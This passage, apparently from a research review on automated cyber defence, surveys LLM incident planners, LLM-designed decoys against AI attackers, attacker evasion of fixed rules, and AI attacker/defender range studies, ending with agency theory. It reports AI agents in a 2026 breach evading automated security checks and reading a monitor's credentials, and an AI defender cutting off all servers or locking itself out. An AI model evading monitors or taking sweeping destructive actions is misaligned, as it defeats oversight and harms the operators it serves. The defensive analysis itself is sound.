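That assurance covers only the choices available to the attacker in the model. The simulated attacker chooses when to attack, but once inside it picks commands at random from a fixed list. It can't invent a method that causes no alerts, flood the defender with false alerts, or anticipate a particular defensive action and prepare for it. The software also needs an estimate of the attacker's strategy to update its belief, so an attacker who behaves differently from the simulated one may distort the calculation of *b*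 as well as the choice of action.

### Language models as planners

Calculations like these need a simulator that shows how a network reacts to each attack and each defence. Few organisations have a good one, according to *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025). They note that a simulation many researchers use as a benchmark covers only around 20 attacker actions and countermeasures. They propose using a language model instead, which has been trained on text about a very wide range of attacks and can describe any action that can be stated in a sentence.

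Their model has 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware. They first trained it on 68,000 examples of incidents with suitable responses. When an incident occurs, the system picks out details such as the identifier of a software flaw and looks them up in outside databases, in case the flaw is newer than the training data. The model then generates three possible actions and simulates the rest of the recovery for each. The system picks the action with the shortest simulated recovery.

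A recovery is complete once responders have contained the attack, worked out its extent, saved the evidence, removed the intruder, fixed the weakness and restored the service. In one test case, ransomware had infected an old Windows server. The reference plan is to disconnect the server, check the rest of the network for the same traffic, copy the disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade all the servers and restore the data from a backup.

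The researchers tested the system on logs from 25 published incidents and five false alarms. They measured recovery time as the number of actions taken, plus a penalty for unnecessary ones. The system averaged 13.46, compared with 16.21 for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 17.28 for OpenAI's o3, which was the slowest. These general-purpose models are now all well behind the best available. The small model failed in almost the same share of recoveries (3.0%) as Gemini (3.3%), so its advantage came mostly from taking fewer unnecessary actions. Without the step that predicts each action's consequences, its average recovery time rose to 20.87.

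Hammar and colleagues argue that their method is better than playbooks because experts don't have to write and update it, and because its instructions name the actual machine and address, where many playbooks give only vague advice. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiments did not include a playbook and show only that the small model beat other language models. Playbooks also don't hallucinate. Hammar and colleagues accept this and say that in most cases a person should check the model's actions before anyone carries them out.

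Their next system tries to detect the model's mistakes. In Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, the model again proposes several actions and predicts how many steps would remain after each. If the predictions differ widely, the system treats this as a sign of guesswork and declines to recommend anything. It tries out the most promising action in a virtual copy of the network, or asks an expert, and gives the result to the model, which then proposes new actions. The measure of agreement is:

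```
agreement  =  exp( −β × average squared distance of the predictions from their mean )
```

The constant β sets how much the agreement score falls when predictions differ. Suppose β is 0.1 and the required agreement is 0.9. If the model predicts that 5, 5 or 6 steps would remain, the agreement is 0.98 and the system recommends an action. If it predicts 3, 6 or 12 steps, the agreement is 0.25 and the system makes no recommendation.

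The measure can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, since three useless actions agree perfectly if the model makes the same optimistic prediction for each. To limit such errors, the researchers prove that an organisation can set the required agreement so that, say, no more than 5% of useless choices get through, provided it has a collection of past cases in which the model's choice was useless. The proof assumes that new cases resemble the collected ones, which may well be false if an attacker uses a new method. The system shortened recovery by up to 30% compared with leading general-purpose models.

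In both systems, only the training takes place before the attack. The software looks up threats and proposes, compares and tests actions during the incident. Neither system therefore produces a fixed response designed offline, even if an analyst approves every step, as in SOCpilot. A company could ask the same model to plan for imaginary incidents, review the plans at leisure and store them as playbooks. Those playbooks would lack much of the precision that Hammar and colleagues value, which comes from reading the logs of the actual attack.

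### Decoys planned from source code

Even before an attack, a company knows its own software in detail. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how to use this knowledge to prepare traps for AI attackers. AI models plan the traps in advance, and fixed code operates them.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 plan the defences for each web application. One, the analyst, reads the application's code and settings, sends requests to a test copy and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. It has no access to the web and receives no information about known flaws. The other, the designer, turns the list into decoy pages, fake addresses within the application, hints that lead to them, honeytokens and detection rules. Automatic checks then reject a plan if, for example, a decoy has the same address as a real page or changes how the real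 application behaves. For one set of 20 applications, the plans averaged about five lures and five or six detection rules each, few enough for a person to read.

During an attack, a program called a router reads the plan and puts each visitor into one of three classes. Everyone starts as normal. A visitor becomes a suspect by sending something that looks like an attack, or by causing five "page not found" errors within 20 requests. The router confirms a visitor as an attacker if the visitor uses a honeytoken, opens a decoy or sends an attack to one of the places the analyst listed. From then on, it sends all the visitor's requests to a shadow, an isolated copy of the application with a fake secret in it. A visitor can never move back to a lower class. The defence never calls an AI model during the attack.

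The researchers tested the plans against two AI attackers. One was Claude Opus 4.8 itself. The other was ARTEX, a publicly released attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026, here running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither knew which application it faced or what was wrong with it. Their instructions warned them to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts. The targets were 40 applications with serious known flaws from a public benchmark, and 20 more that the researchers assembled after designing the defence. This is how many real applications the attackers compromised:

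| Attacker and targets | No defence | Fixed plan | Fixed plan, live AI responder and extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 0 (39 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the missing runs in the middle row were thrown out by the researchers because ARTEX had used a forbidden web tool. ARTEX did not compromise the real application in any of those runs. It also compromised none of the 30 applications that it could break into without the defence and for which the fixed plan had a valid run. With so few applications, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 11.6%.

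The defence didn't make ARTEX's attacks fail, and they worked on the shadow in 14 of the first 40 cases and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router typically confirmed ARTEX after five or six requests, or 20 to 27 seconds, and the shadow then handled more than 90% of ARTEX's traffic. ARTEX often failed to notice the change. Across all 110 valid runs against the decoys, it reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. In five of those reports, it correctly called something else a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret.

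Across the experiments, the median cost of planning was $2.00 to $2.40 per application, and the median time was 7 to 16 minutes. A company could afford a new plan with every software release, but it would also have to run the shadow, which requires a second copy of everything the application needs.

### What the live responder added

In the last column of the table, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 watches the attack and keeps adding decoys to the shadow, which costs nearly $2 more per attack. Compromises by the Claude attacker fell from five to one, which could easily be chance (p = 0.22), and ARTEX already had none. Roh and colleagues found no significant difference on any other measure either, including how often the attacker believed a fake secret.

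This is weak evidence against live AI defenders in general. The responder started only after the router had confirmed the attacker. By then the attacker could no longer reach the real application, so the responder had almost no chance to prevent a compromise. That version of the defence also had extra router rules, which may explain the drop from five to one. In these tests, though, a fixed plan left little for a live responder to improve.

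The plans' success also depended on how the attackers behaved. The analyst's list included the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for the first set. In six cases where the analyst missed the flaw and ARTEX could otherwise have broken in, the router still caught ARTEX because ARTEX first touched a lure or attacked another place on the list. In one of these cases, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to a page that didn't exist before opening a decoy. A more patient attacker that went straight to the flaw might have reached it before doing anything that triggered the router.

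Several limits of the study bear on whether a company could rely on such a defence.

- The researchers ran each attacker once per application and version of the defence. AI attackers vary from one attempt to the next, and nobody knows how often a second attempt would have succeeded.
- They did not compare the decoys with plain blocking. A router that simply refused every request from a confirmed attacker might have protected the applications just as well, without a shadow.
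- The attackers could not change identity. The router treated everything that came in through the attacker's connection as one visitor. On the open internet, an attacker who switched to a new address could start again as a normal visitor, with whatever it had learned about the decoys.
- The test of harmless traffic was easy. An automatic visitor that followed links was never confirmed as an attacker in 117 runs, but it didn't log in, search or upload anything. A customer whom the router confirmed by mistake would stay on the shadow, perhaps placing orders that the company would never receive.
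- All the flaws were public, dating from 2017 to 2024, and the planning model may have read about them in training. That would make its lists better than they would be for a flaw nobody has found yet.

The first row of the table is weaker evidence, because the researchers developed the defence on those 40 applications and against that attacker. The 20 new applications are a fairer test, and the fixed plan protected all of them.

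The planners were AI agents. The analyst explored files and decided which requests to send to the test copy, and the designer worked towards a goal the researchers set. The study therefore tests whether AI can design a defence offline, but it does not show whether a predictor could have written the same plans.

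## How attackers who adapt defeat fixed responses

Real attackers have more freedom than Hammar and Stadler's simulated intruder, which could choose only when to attack, or the AI attackers that Roh and colleagues tested against decoys, which could not change identity. An adaptive attacker, human or AI, observes or guesses how a defence reacts and changes method accordingly. Such an attacker can avoid triggering the response, finish before it takes effect, trigger it on purpose, take over the software that runs it, or prepare for what it will do. Each of these tactics has a decent fixed remedy, but a remedy for one often makes another easier.

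### Avoiding the trigger

A rule describes what an attack usually looks like, but an attacker can often get the same result with something that looks different. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, demonstrated this for programs that passively monitor network traffic. Such a program must predict how the destination machine will interpret each packet, and machines differ in how they handle odd or damaged ones. If the monitor accepts a packet that the destination discards, or the reverse, the two end up with different messages, and the monitor's version may be harmless while the destination's contains an attack. They tested four popular commercial products, and all four were vulnerable.

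A good fixed remedy is to put the monitor in line and have it discard or rewrite any traffic that machines could interpret in two ways. Enforcing the rule at the destination is better still. The payroll company's salary-page rule looks for a particular address in each request, so it fails if the web server accepts another spelling of that address. A check inside the web server avoids this problem because it runs after the server has worked out which page the visitor wants.

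Rules that search logs have a similar problem. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, analysed a widely used set of these rules and found that attackers could easily evade almost half. Many of the rules look for particular text in the command that starts a program, and attackers can often write the same command another way. Many organisations take their rules from public collections, which attackers can read too. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) describes a program that automatically searches for variants by finding different tools with the same effect.

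An attacker who can evade half the rules may still be noticed, because an intrusion has many steps. If an intruder took ten steps and each had an independent 50% chance of slipping past, only about one intrusion in a thousand would set off no alert. But an attacker who has read the rules can check each step against them beforehand, and is then much more likely to go unnoticed.

To catch attacks that evade fixed rules, Uetz and colleagues built AMIDES, which learns to recognise log entries that closely resemble a rule without matching it. They tested it on four weeks of events from a large company's network and more than 500 handmade evasions. It detected most of the evasions with no false alerts. However, the researchers wrote the evasions to get past the rules, not AMIDES itself, which anyone can download and practise against.

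According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents in the July 2026 intrusion evaded automated security checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding humans.

### Finishing before the response

A response prevents harm only if

```
time to detect  +  time to act  <  time until the harm is done
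```

Automation shortens only the time to act.

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two exercises in which its testers used the same methods to attack a government services body and a water company at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that one security team caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The other never responded, because thousands of false alarms had hidden the real ones. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, identifies the quick team as the water company's. Even so, IntelFusions says the testers took control of the Windows domain, the system that manages accounts and machines, at both organisations.

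By CrowdStrike's figures, the quick team was fast enough to stop an average criminal, but the fastest intruder would have reached a second machine before even the two-minute response. Software that isolated a machine as soon as it detected the malicious program might have acted in time.

Some attacks do their harm in the same event that triggers the rule. If an intruder copies the whole salary file in one request, the theft is complete before any rule that counts downloads can respond, and isolating the machine afterwards does not undo it.

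The best fixed remedy is to make the harm take longer. The payroll company could wait 24 hours before paying into a newly entered bank account, limit how fast any account can download files, and keep backups that nobody, including administrators, can delete for 30 days. These delays apply to everyone, so they work even if no alert fires. They also give the slower parts of the defence, including people, time to respond. The drawback is that honest employees have to wait too, for example when a clerk corrects a mistyped bank account on payday.

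### Setting the response off on purpose

In the early 2000s, researchers built systems that wrote their own blocking rules. These systems collected suspicious traffic, worked out what the samples had in common and blocked any traffic that contained it. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could include a piece of ordinary traffic in the suspicious samples, causing the system to block the company's own customers. The attack is named after allergies, in which the immune system attacks something harmless.

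One safeguard is to test each new rule on stored normal traffic and discard any rule that would block it. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok (2007) argue that this is not enough and devise two attacks that get past it. One difficulty is that the stored traffic can't include pages the company publishes later.

A rule written in advance can't learn a bad condition in this way, but an attacker can still trigger it deliberately. Ptacek and Newsham warned that someone who forges the sender's address on an attack can make an automatic defence cut off an innocent site. *Fast and Automated Generation of Attack Signatures* describes a similar problem with defences that stop a program when they detect an attack on it. Repeated attacks cause repeated restarts, so an attacker can keep the service unavailable without ever breaking in, for as long as the attacks continue.

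The cost calculation for acting without asking a person assumed that needless responses happen by chance, so their cost depended on how often harmless activity matched the rule. Once an attacker can cause false alarms at will, the company should ask how much harm the response could do if it ran as often as its limits allow. In the earlier example, isolating a laptop needlessly costs $200. With a cap of 20 isolations every ten minutes, an attacker could cause $4,000 of damage in ten minutes. The company can survive that, but without a cap the same rule might close the office.

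The best fixed remedy is to choose actions that affect only whoever triggers them. If a stranger is guessing a clerk's password, ending the suspicious session and requiring a second login check will stop the stranger and let the clerk keep working, whereas locking the account shuts the clerk out too. A list of machines and addresses that software may never block also helps, but it gives attackers a reason to take over one of them.

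### Taking over the responder

Software that can isolate any machine and disable any account is valuable to an intruder. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended practice networks. In one case, the network imitated a technology company with about 20 machines. The defending agent changed every password in the Windows domain but left the default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacking agent logged in to those tools and searched their records. It found the commands the defender had used to set the new passwords, took an administrator's password from them and gained control of the domain. The attacker also used one of the tools to run commands on the machines being monitored.

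The defender in this case was an AI agent, but a playbook that changed passwords and logged its own commands would have leaked the new passwords in the same way. The Next Web reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents also read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them. An attacker can benefit just from watching the responders. At the organisation that never reacted to CISA's exercise, the testers read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

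An attacker can also disable a monitor. Ptacek and Newsham point out that a monitor watching from the side "fails open", meaning that if someone crashes or overloads it, traffic keeps flowing unmonitored. Its owner can instead put it in line and have it fail closed, so that traffic stops when the monitor does. But then an attacker who crashes the monitor also cuts off the company's traffic, which may have been the aim. The payroll company could reasonably have its monitoring fail open for the home page and closed for the salary page.

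The best fixed remedy is to separate the response software from the machines it protects. It should have its own network and accounts, and those machines should have no way to log in to it. Its account should be able to isolate a machine but not run commands on one, so that someone who stole the account could cause an outage but not read files. Logs should be copied to storage that allows new entries but not changes, much as Tripwire's users kept its fingerprints on a protected disk, and passwords should never appear in the logs. A second system can raise an alert when the security software on a machine misses its once-a-minute report. Having it isolate such machines automatically is riskier, because a network fault would look like an attack on every machine at once.

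### Planning past the response

An attacker who knows what the defence will do can plan around it. If an intruder knows that the payroll playbook disables any account that touches too many servers, he can get a second account before he uses the first one carelessly. He can then continue with the second account after the playbook disables the first.

In one of the practice networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, two web servers had the same flaw, and an attacker could reach four databases through either one. A defending agent on the first server closed the flaw there within five minutes, but the attacker went in through the second server and captured four of the six target files. In a network of 30 machines with ten identical web servers, a defending agent on one of them reduced the number of files the attacker captured from 20 to 18.

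Game theory shows that a defender can fix its responses in advance and still surprise an attacker. Suppose a company has two assets, worth 10 and 6, and can guard only one of them. An attacker goes for one asset and gets it if it is unguarded. If the company always guards the more valuable asset, the attacker takes the other and the company loses 6.

Now suppose the company guards the first asset with probability *q* and the second otherwise, drawing afresh each night. It publishes *q* but keeps each night's draw secret. Its average loss is:

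```
if the attacker chooses the first asset     10 × (1 − q)
if the attacker chooses the second asset     6 × q
```

The attacker will choose the asset with the larger average loss, so the company does best when the two losses are equal. That happens at *q* = 10/16, or 62.5%, where the average loss is 3.75 whichever asset the attacker chooses. The company loses less this way than by always guarding the better asset, even though it has committed itself to a rule and told the attacker what it is. Games in which one side commits first and the other responds are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied them in the 1930s. In 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began using a program based on such games to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols. Hammar and Stadler's defender, which acts at random with set probabilities, relies on the same idea.

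The result depends on the attacker not seeing the draw. If he can find out where the guard is before he chooses, he always takes the other asset, and the average loss is

```
0.625 × 6  +  0.375 × 10  =  7.5
```

This is worse than the 6 the company would lose by always guarding the first asset. A random defence therefore needs a responder that leaks no information, which can be hard to achieve, as the case of the agent that read its opponent's logs shows.

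The calculation also assumes a single attempt. If the attacker loses nothing by being caught, he can come back every night until the guard is in the wrong place. Catching him therefore has to end the attack, by closing the route he used or at least making him start again. For the payroll company, randomness would suit decisions such as which servers to inspect closely tonight and where to move the decoys, but not whether to isolate a laptop that is clearly infected.

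### More kinds of attack than responses

Randomness helps a defender make better use of a few responses, but it doesn't create new ones. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described this kind of limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety. A regulator, such as a thermostat or a security team, tries to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. If it has few distinct responses, it can't do this against many distinct disturbances.

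Suppose there are 12 kinds of attack and the company has three responses. Suppose also that no response makes two different attacks end in the same way. Each response can then produce the outcome the company wants, "intruder out, payroll running", against one attack at most. Three responses can therefore deal with at most three of the 12 attacks. The general form is:

```
number of different outcomes  ≥  number of disturbances ÷ number of responses
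```

With 12 attacks and three responses, at least one response must cover four or more attacks. By assumption, attacks met with the same response all end differently, so there must be at least four outcomes.

In practice, not every attack needs a different response. Disabling a clerk's account stops every intruder who depends on it, however they got the password. The number of different responses a defender needs may therefore be far smaller than the number of ways to attack.

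The law doesn't apply to full isolation, because isolation breaks its assumption completely. If the company disconnects every machine, all 12 attacks, and any others that need the network, end the same way, with the intruder cut off and the payroll stopped. The company doesn't have to know which of these attacks it faces, because the differences between them no longer affect the outcome. But disconnecting the machines also blocks salary changes, supplier invoices and customers' orders.

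Milder measures provide some of the same protection with fewer drawbacks. Removing an unused program prevents all attacks on it, including ones nobody has invented yet. A second login check stops most attacks that rely on a stolen password. A company with a short playbook can benefit more from reducing the number of attacks that reach it than from adding branches to the playbook.

### AI attackers against a hardened network

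AI attackers could make the shortage of responses worse, because they can try many methods with little effort. The strongest recent evidence is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range, or practice network for attacks, that the UK institute has built. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted way in, and its designers gave it stronger security controls.

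Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

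Models seem to be getting better at adapting in other tests too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of complete attacks that require a model to plan, adapt and recover from failed steps.

Zero Energy is good evidence that careful preparation alone no longer keeps the best AI attackers out. It is much weaker evidence about fixed responses, because nothing in the network responded to the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against misuse. An intruder who experiments freely during a 15-hour attack has many chances to touch a decoy or match a rule. It is unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have avoided doing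 so, since it had no reason to try.

Most attackers are not yet this inventive. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that the agency says none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. For now, AI mostly lets attackers use familiar methods faster and more often, so a fixed response that worked against those methods last year should still work if it runs in time.

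### What AI defenders achieved

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is one of the few studies to put an autonomous defender and an AI attacker in the same network. The attacker in each of these contests was Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time that Anthropic has since surpassed. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own machines. On two of the practice networks, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues hid a target file on each machine or database and gave the attacker an hour. It captured this many:

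| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| An agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The defences that lost nothing cost between $1.31 and $63 a session. The cheapest ran a single copy of Claude with administrator access to all 30 machines, and the most expensive ran 30 separate copies.

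The zero file losses are less impressive than they look because, in the larger network, the defending agents set every machine's firewall to refuse all traffic, which made every server unreachable. Full isolation sacrifices service, as Ashby's law would suggest, but the experiment did not count that loss because the network had no customers or staff. A one-line script that did the same when the attack began would also have prevented any file loss, and it would have cost nothing to run.

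Two other networks are more realistic, so they are better tests. In both, the defender had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a full description of the network. On the company network, where the attacker found the new passwords in the logs, the attack took 12 hours and 9 minutes instead of 4 hours and 11 minutes, and the attacker took over six machines instead of 11. The extra eight hours could be valuable if a person used them.

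With alias2-mini defending the same network, the attacker again took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender. The small model detected suspicious activity sooner than Claude had and ran 66 agents in parallel, but most of them worked on things unrelated to the attack. After four hours, it changed the login settings on its own machine and permanently locked itself out. An agent can invent more responses than a playbook contains. Under Ashby's law, a defender needs a variety of responses, but the law doesn't guarantee that variety is enough.

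The last network imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency. Claude detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked its address 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for six more hours to get around the block and took over nothing. Blocking an address after thousands of alerts is a standard fixed response, and a script would have done it without the 16-minute delay. When alias2-mini defended this network, it contributed very little, because it put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of the firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still made no progress, because strong passwords and limits on login attempts, both fixed defences, were already in place.

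In their summary, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0 and 55%, but that range leaves out the single guards on the larger network and alias2-mini's failure on the company network. The comparison on the last network is also uneven, because the attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take everything without a defender, while the researchers ended the defended runs after about seven and five hours. They ran each contest on the realistic networks only once, and the attackers made so much noise that they were probably easier to detect than skilled intruders would be.

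The researchers argue that an AI defender has an advantage because its responses vary from run to run, so an attacker can't predict them. The guarding game shows that a fixed rule with a random draw can also be unpredictable. The draw's probabilities are known, whereas nobody chose the odds that alias2-mini would lock itself out. The study didn't test a good playbook against the same attacker, so its results don't show how much the agents added.

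Defenders also have less freedom to experiment than attackers. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, agrees with Hutchins that an attacking program can measure its own success more easily than a defending one. Chismon adds that a defender acts on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. The NCSC proposes judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon thinks autonomous defence is not ready for organisations to rely on, although the NCSC is developing AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

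### How long a rule stays useful

A fixed response starts to lose value when attackers have a reason to study it. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) observed this about systems that wrote blocking rules automatically. The first ones worked very well because they were not widely deployed, so worm writers had not bothered to vary their attacks. A rule may last for years at one company but fail much sooner in a product that thousands of companies use.

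There is little direct evidence on how long a rule keeps working once attackers know about it. Records from rules in use are mixed. Teuwen and Zambon found some incidents that only brand-new rules detected and others that only very old ones did.

Maintainers revise many of their rules, but some changes are small updates to a list that leave the idea behind the rule the same. In April 2024, for example, the security company Sekoia.io added one more email provider to a rule about forwarded mail and one more error code to a rule about password guessing, according to its *Built-in detection rules changelog*.

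How quickly a rule ages depends mostly on what it matches. An attacker can replace an internet address in minutes and reword a command in not much longer. It is harder to give up a step that the attack needs, such as reading stored passwords or deleting backups. The security analyst David Bianco made this point in 2013 with his "pyramid of pain", which ranks the things a defender can detect by how much trouble it causes an attacker to change them. The payroll company might use a schedule like this:

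| What the rule matches | When to revise it |
|---|---|
| A known bad address or file | Automatically, at least daily, with an expiry date on every entry |
| The wording of a command | Whenever a test variant gets past it |
| An attempt to exploit a particular flaw | Within hours of the flaw becoming public, then retire the rule once every machine has the repair |
| A step that most attacks need | After each drill or real intrusion, and when the company changes its software |
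| Contact with a decoy | When someone touches the decoy or its location leaks |

The third row is becoming harder to keep up with. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now repair hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project repaired more than a thousand in one month. Nobody can write and check a rule by hand for each one. Installing the repairs quickly is better where possible, and rules about steps that most attacks need can provide some protection where it isn't.

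AI also makes it cheaper to test a defence before attacking it. An attacker can install a copy of a security product that is on the market and have a model search for a way past it. At the prices in the Zero Energy test, a hundred attempts would cost less than $20,000. A gang could then use a method that worked against every customer with the same rules. As a result, a widely sold rule could remain useful for days instead of months, though no measurements yet confirm this. A company can protect itself somewhat by adding private rules and decoys that attackers cannot buy.

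Defenders can use AI to rewrite their rules faster too. Roh and colleagues' planners produced a new set of decoys for an application in minutes. Testing a rule takes longer than writing it, because a rule that runs without human approval must be shown to be harmless on ordinary days, busy days and the last day of the month. A company that tests a new blocking rule for four weeks can't replace it every week. It can let a new rule raise alerts immediately, but let it block only after it has run long enough without a serious mistake.

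## Whether a predictor can design responses without the whole becoming an agent

In Roh and colleagues' tests, fixed code ran the decoys, but AI agents had planned them. A company might have a predictor plan them instead. Whether the whole system would then be an agent depends on how one defines an agent, and on whether one judges the playbook alone or together with the predictor that writes it.

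### Two accounts of agency

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree, with three components.

- Affordances are the actions open to a system.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal.
- Intelligence is knowledge, together with the ability to learn and to reason.

They claim that an AI needs all three to cause the loss of control they fear, so taking away any one would remove most of the risk.

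Goal-directedness is the hardest to spot. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal in this sense, but one whose training artificially counts one class double does have a preference. By that standard, an intrusion detector has a slight preference if its training treats a missed attack as ten times worse than a false alarm. The payroll company can avoid this by having the detector output a plain probability and weighting the mistakes in the threshold instead, where people can read the weights.

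Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test instead. A system is an agent if it would have acted differently had its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Its chance of getting the cheese is:

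```
aiming right   0.75 × 0.9  +  0.25 × 0.1  =  0.70
aiming left    0.75 × 0.1  +  0.25 × 0.9  =  0.30
```

The mouse does best to aim right. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will aim left. It will also aim left if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The mouse is an agent because its choice depends on what the choice leads to. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

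### Thermostats, tables and playbooks

If a thermostat's heater is replaced with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. The same is true of most policies, the rules for choosing actions that an AI learns in training. A policy frozen after training stays the same even if its actions begin to have different effects, but training under the new conditions would have produced a different policy.

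The other verdicts here come from applying the test to cases closer to a company's defences. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table. Programmers have filled the table with every sensible conversation up to a certain length, so the machine seems intelligent although it only looks up replies. The table's entries stay the same whatever effects the replies have, but the programmers would have written different entries if the replies had different effects, so here too the agent is the table plus its makers.

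A playbook is a much smaller table. Suppose that, after a software update, disabling an account also emails a password reset link to a mailbox that the intruder can read. The playbook for stolen accounts will keep disabling accounts, even though each time this lets the intruder set a new password, so it fails the test. The process that writes the playbook passes, because the head of security would change that step as soon as she found out.

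If a supplier rewrites a list of blocking rules every hour, whether the list and the supplier together count as an agent depends on how the supplier rewrites it. If the supplier just adds each newly reported bad address, they don't count, because the list would keep growing in the same way even if blocking addresses no longer did any good. If the supplier checks which rules stopped attacks in the past hour and replaces the ones that didn't, they do count, because together they adapt to the effects of their own actions.

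Bengio and colleagues' three components give finer grades for the same five systems:

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One switch | Slight: it favours a set temperature | None |
| Block's table | Replies only | None of its own | None while it runs |
| Frozen policy | Whatever its developers connect it to | Often strong, left over from training | Stored knowledge, sometimes reasoning |
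| Playbook | Can cut off accounts and machines | Slight: its steps favour containment | None |
| Hourly rule feed | Can block traffic | Slight: its rules favour blocking | None |

The two accounts differ on frozen policies. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program that no longer learns as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but it would normally fail the adaptation test on its own. The difference matters for language models, which usually run with frozen weights yet still try something else when a command fails. Such a model passes the test if the record of failed commands counts as its way of learning how the world works, and fails if the record is just another input to a fixed rule. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller chooses.

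By the same reasoning, a version of Block's table with an entry for every possible failure would be very hard to distinguish from an agent. A ten-step playbook has branches for only a few failures, so it is much easier to distinguish from an agent.

### Scientist AI and its intended uses

The 2025 design for Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes causal theories and weights them by how well they explain the data. An inference machine uses those theories to answer questions of the form "Given X, how probable is Y?" It keeps no memory from one question to the next, so the same question always gets the same answer.

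*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact version, in which the Predictor's training data separates facts from claims. If a hacker boasts on a forum that an exploit works on every version of some software, the data records that somebody wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. The aim is for the Predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating them and their goals. The separation should also give some protection against attackers who plant false reports in the training data.

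Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it rewards or penalises a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those consequences. The paper proves a bound on the risk that training goes wrong anyway:

```
chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor  ≤  C × R
```

Among untrained Predictors with about the same overall error, R is the largest share that would be dangerous. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. The theorem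 doesn't assume independence. In practice, nobody can compute C or R directly.

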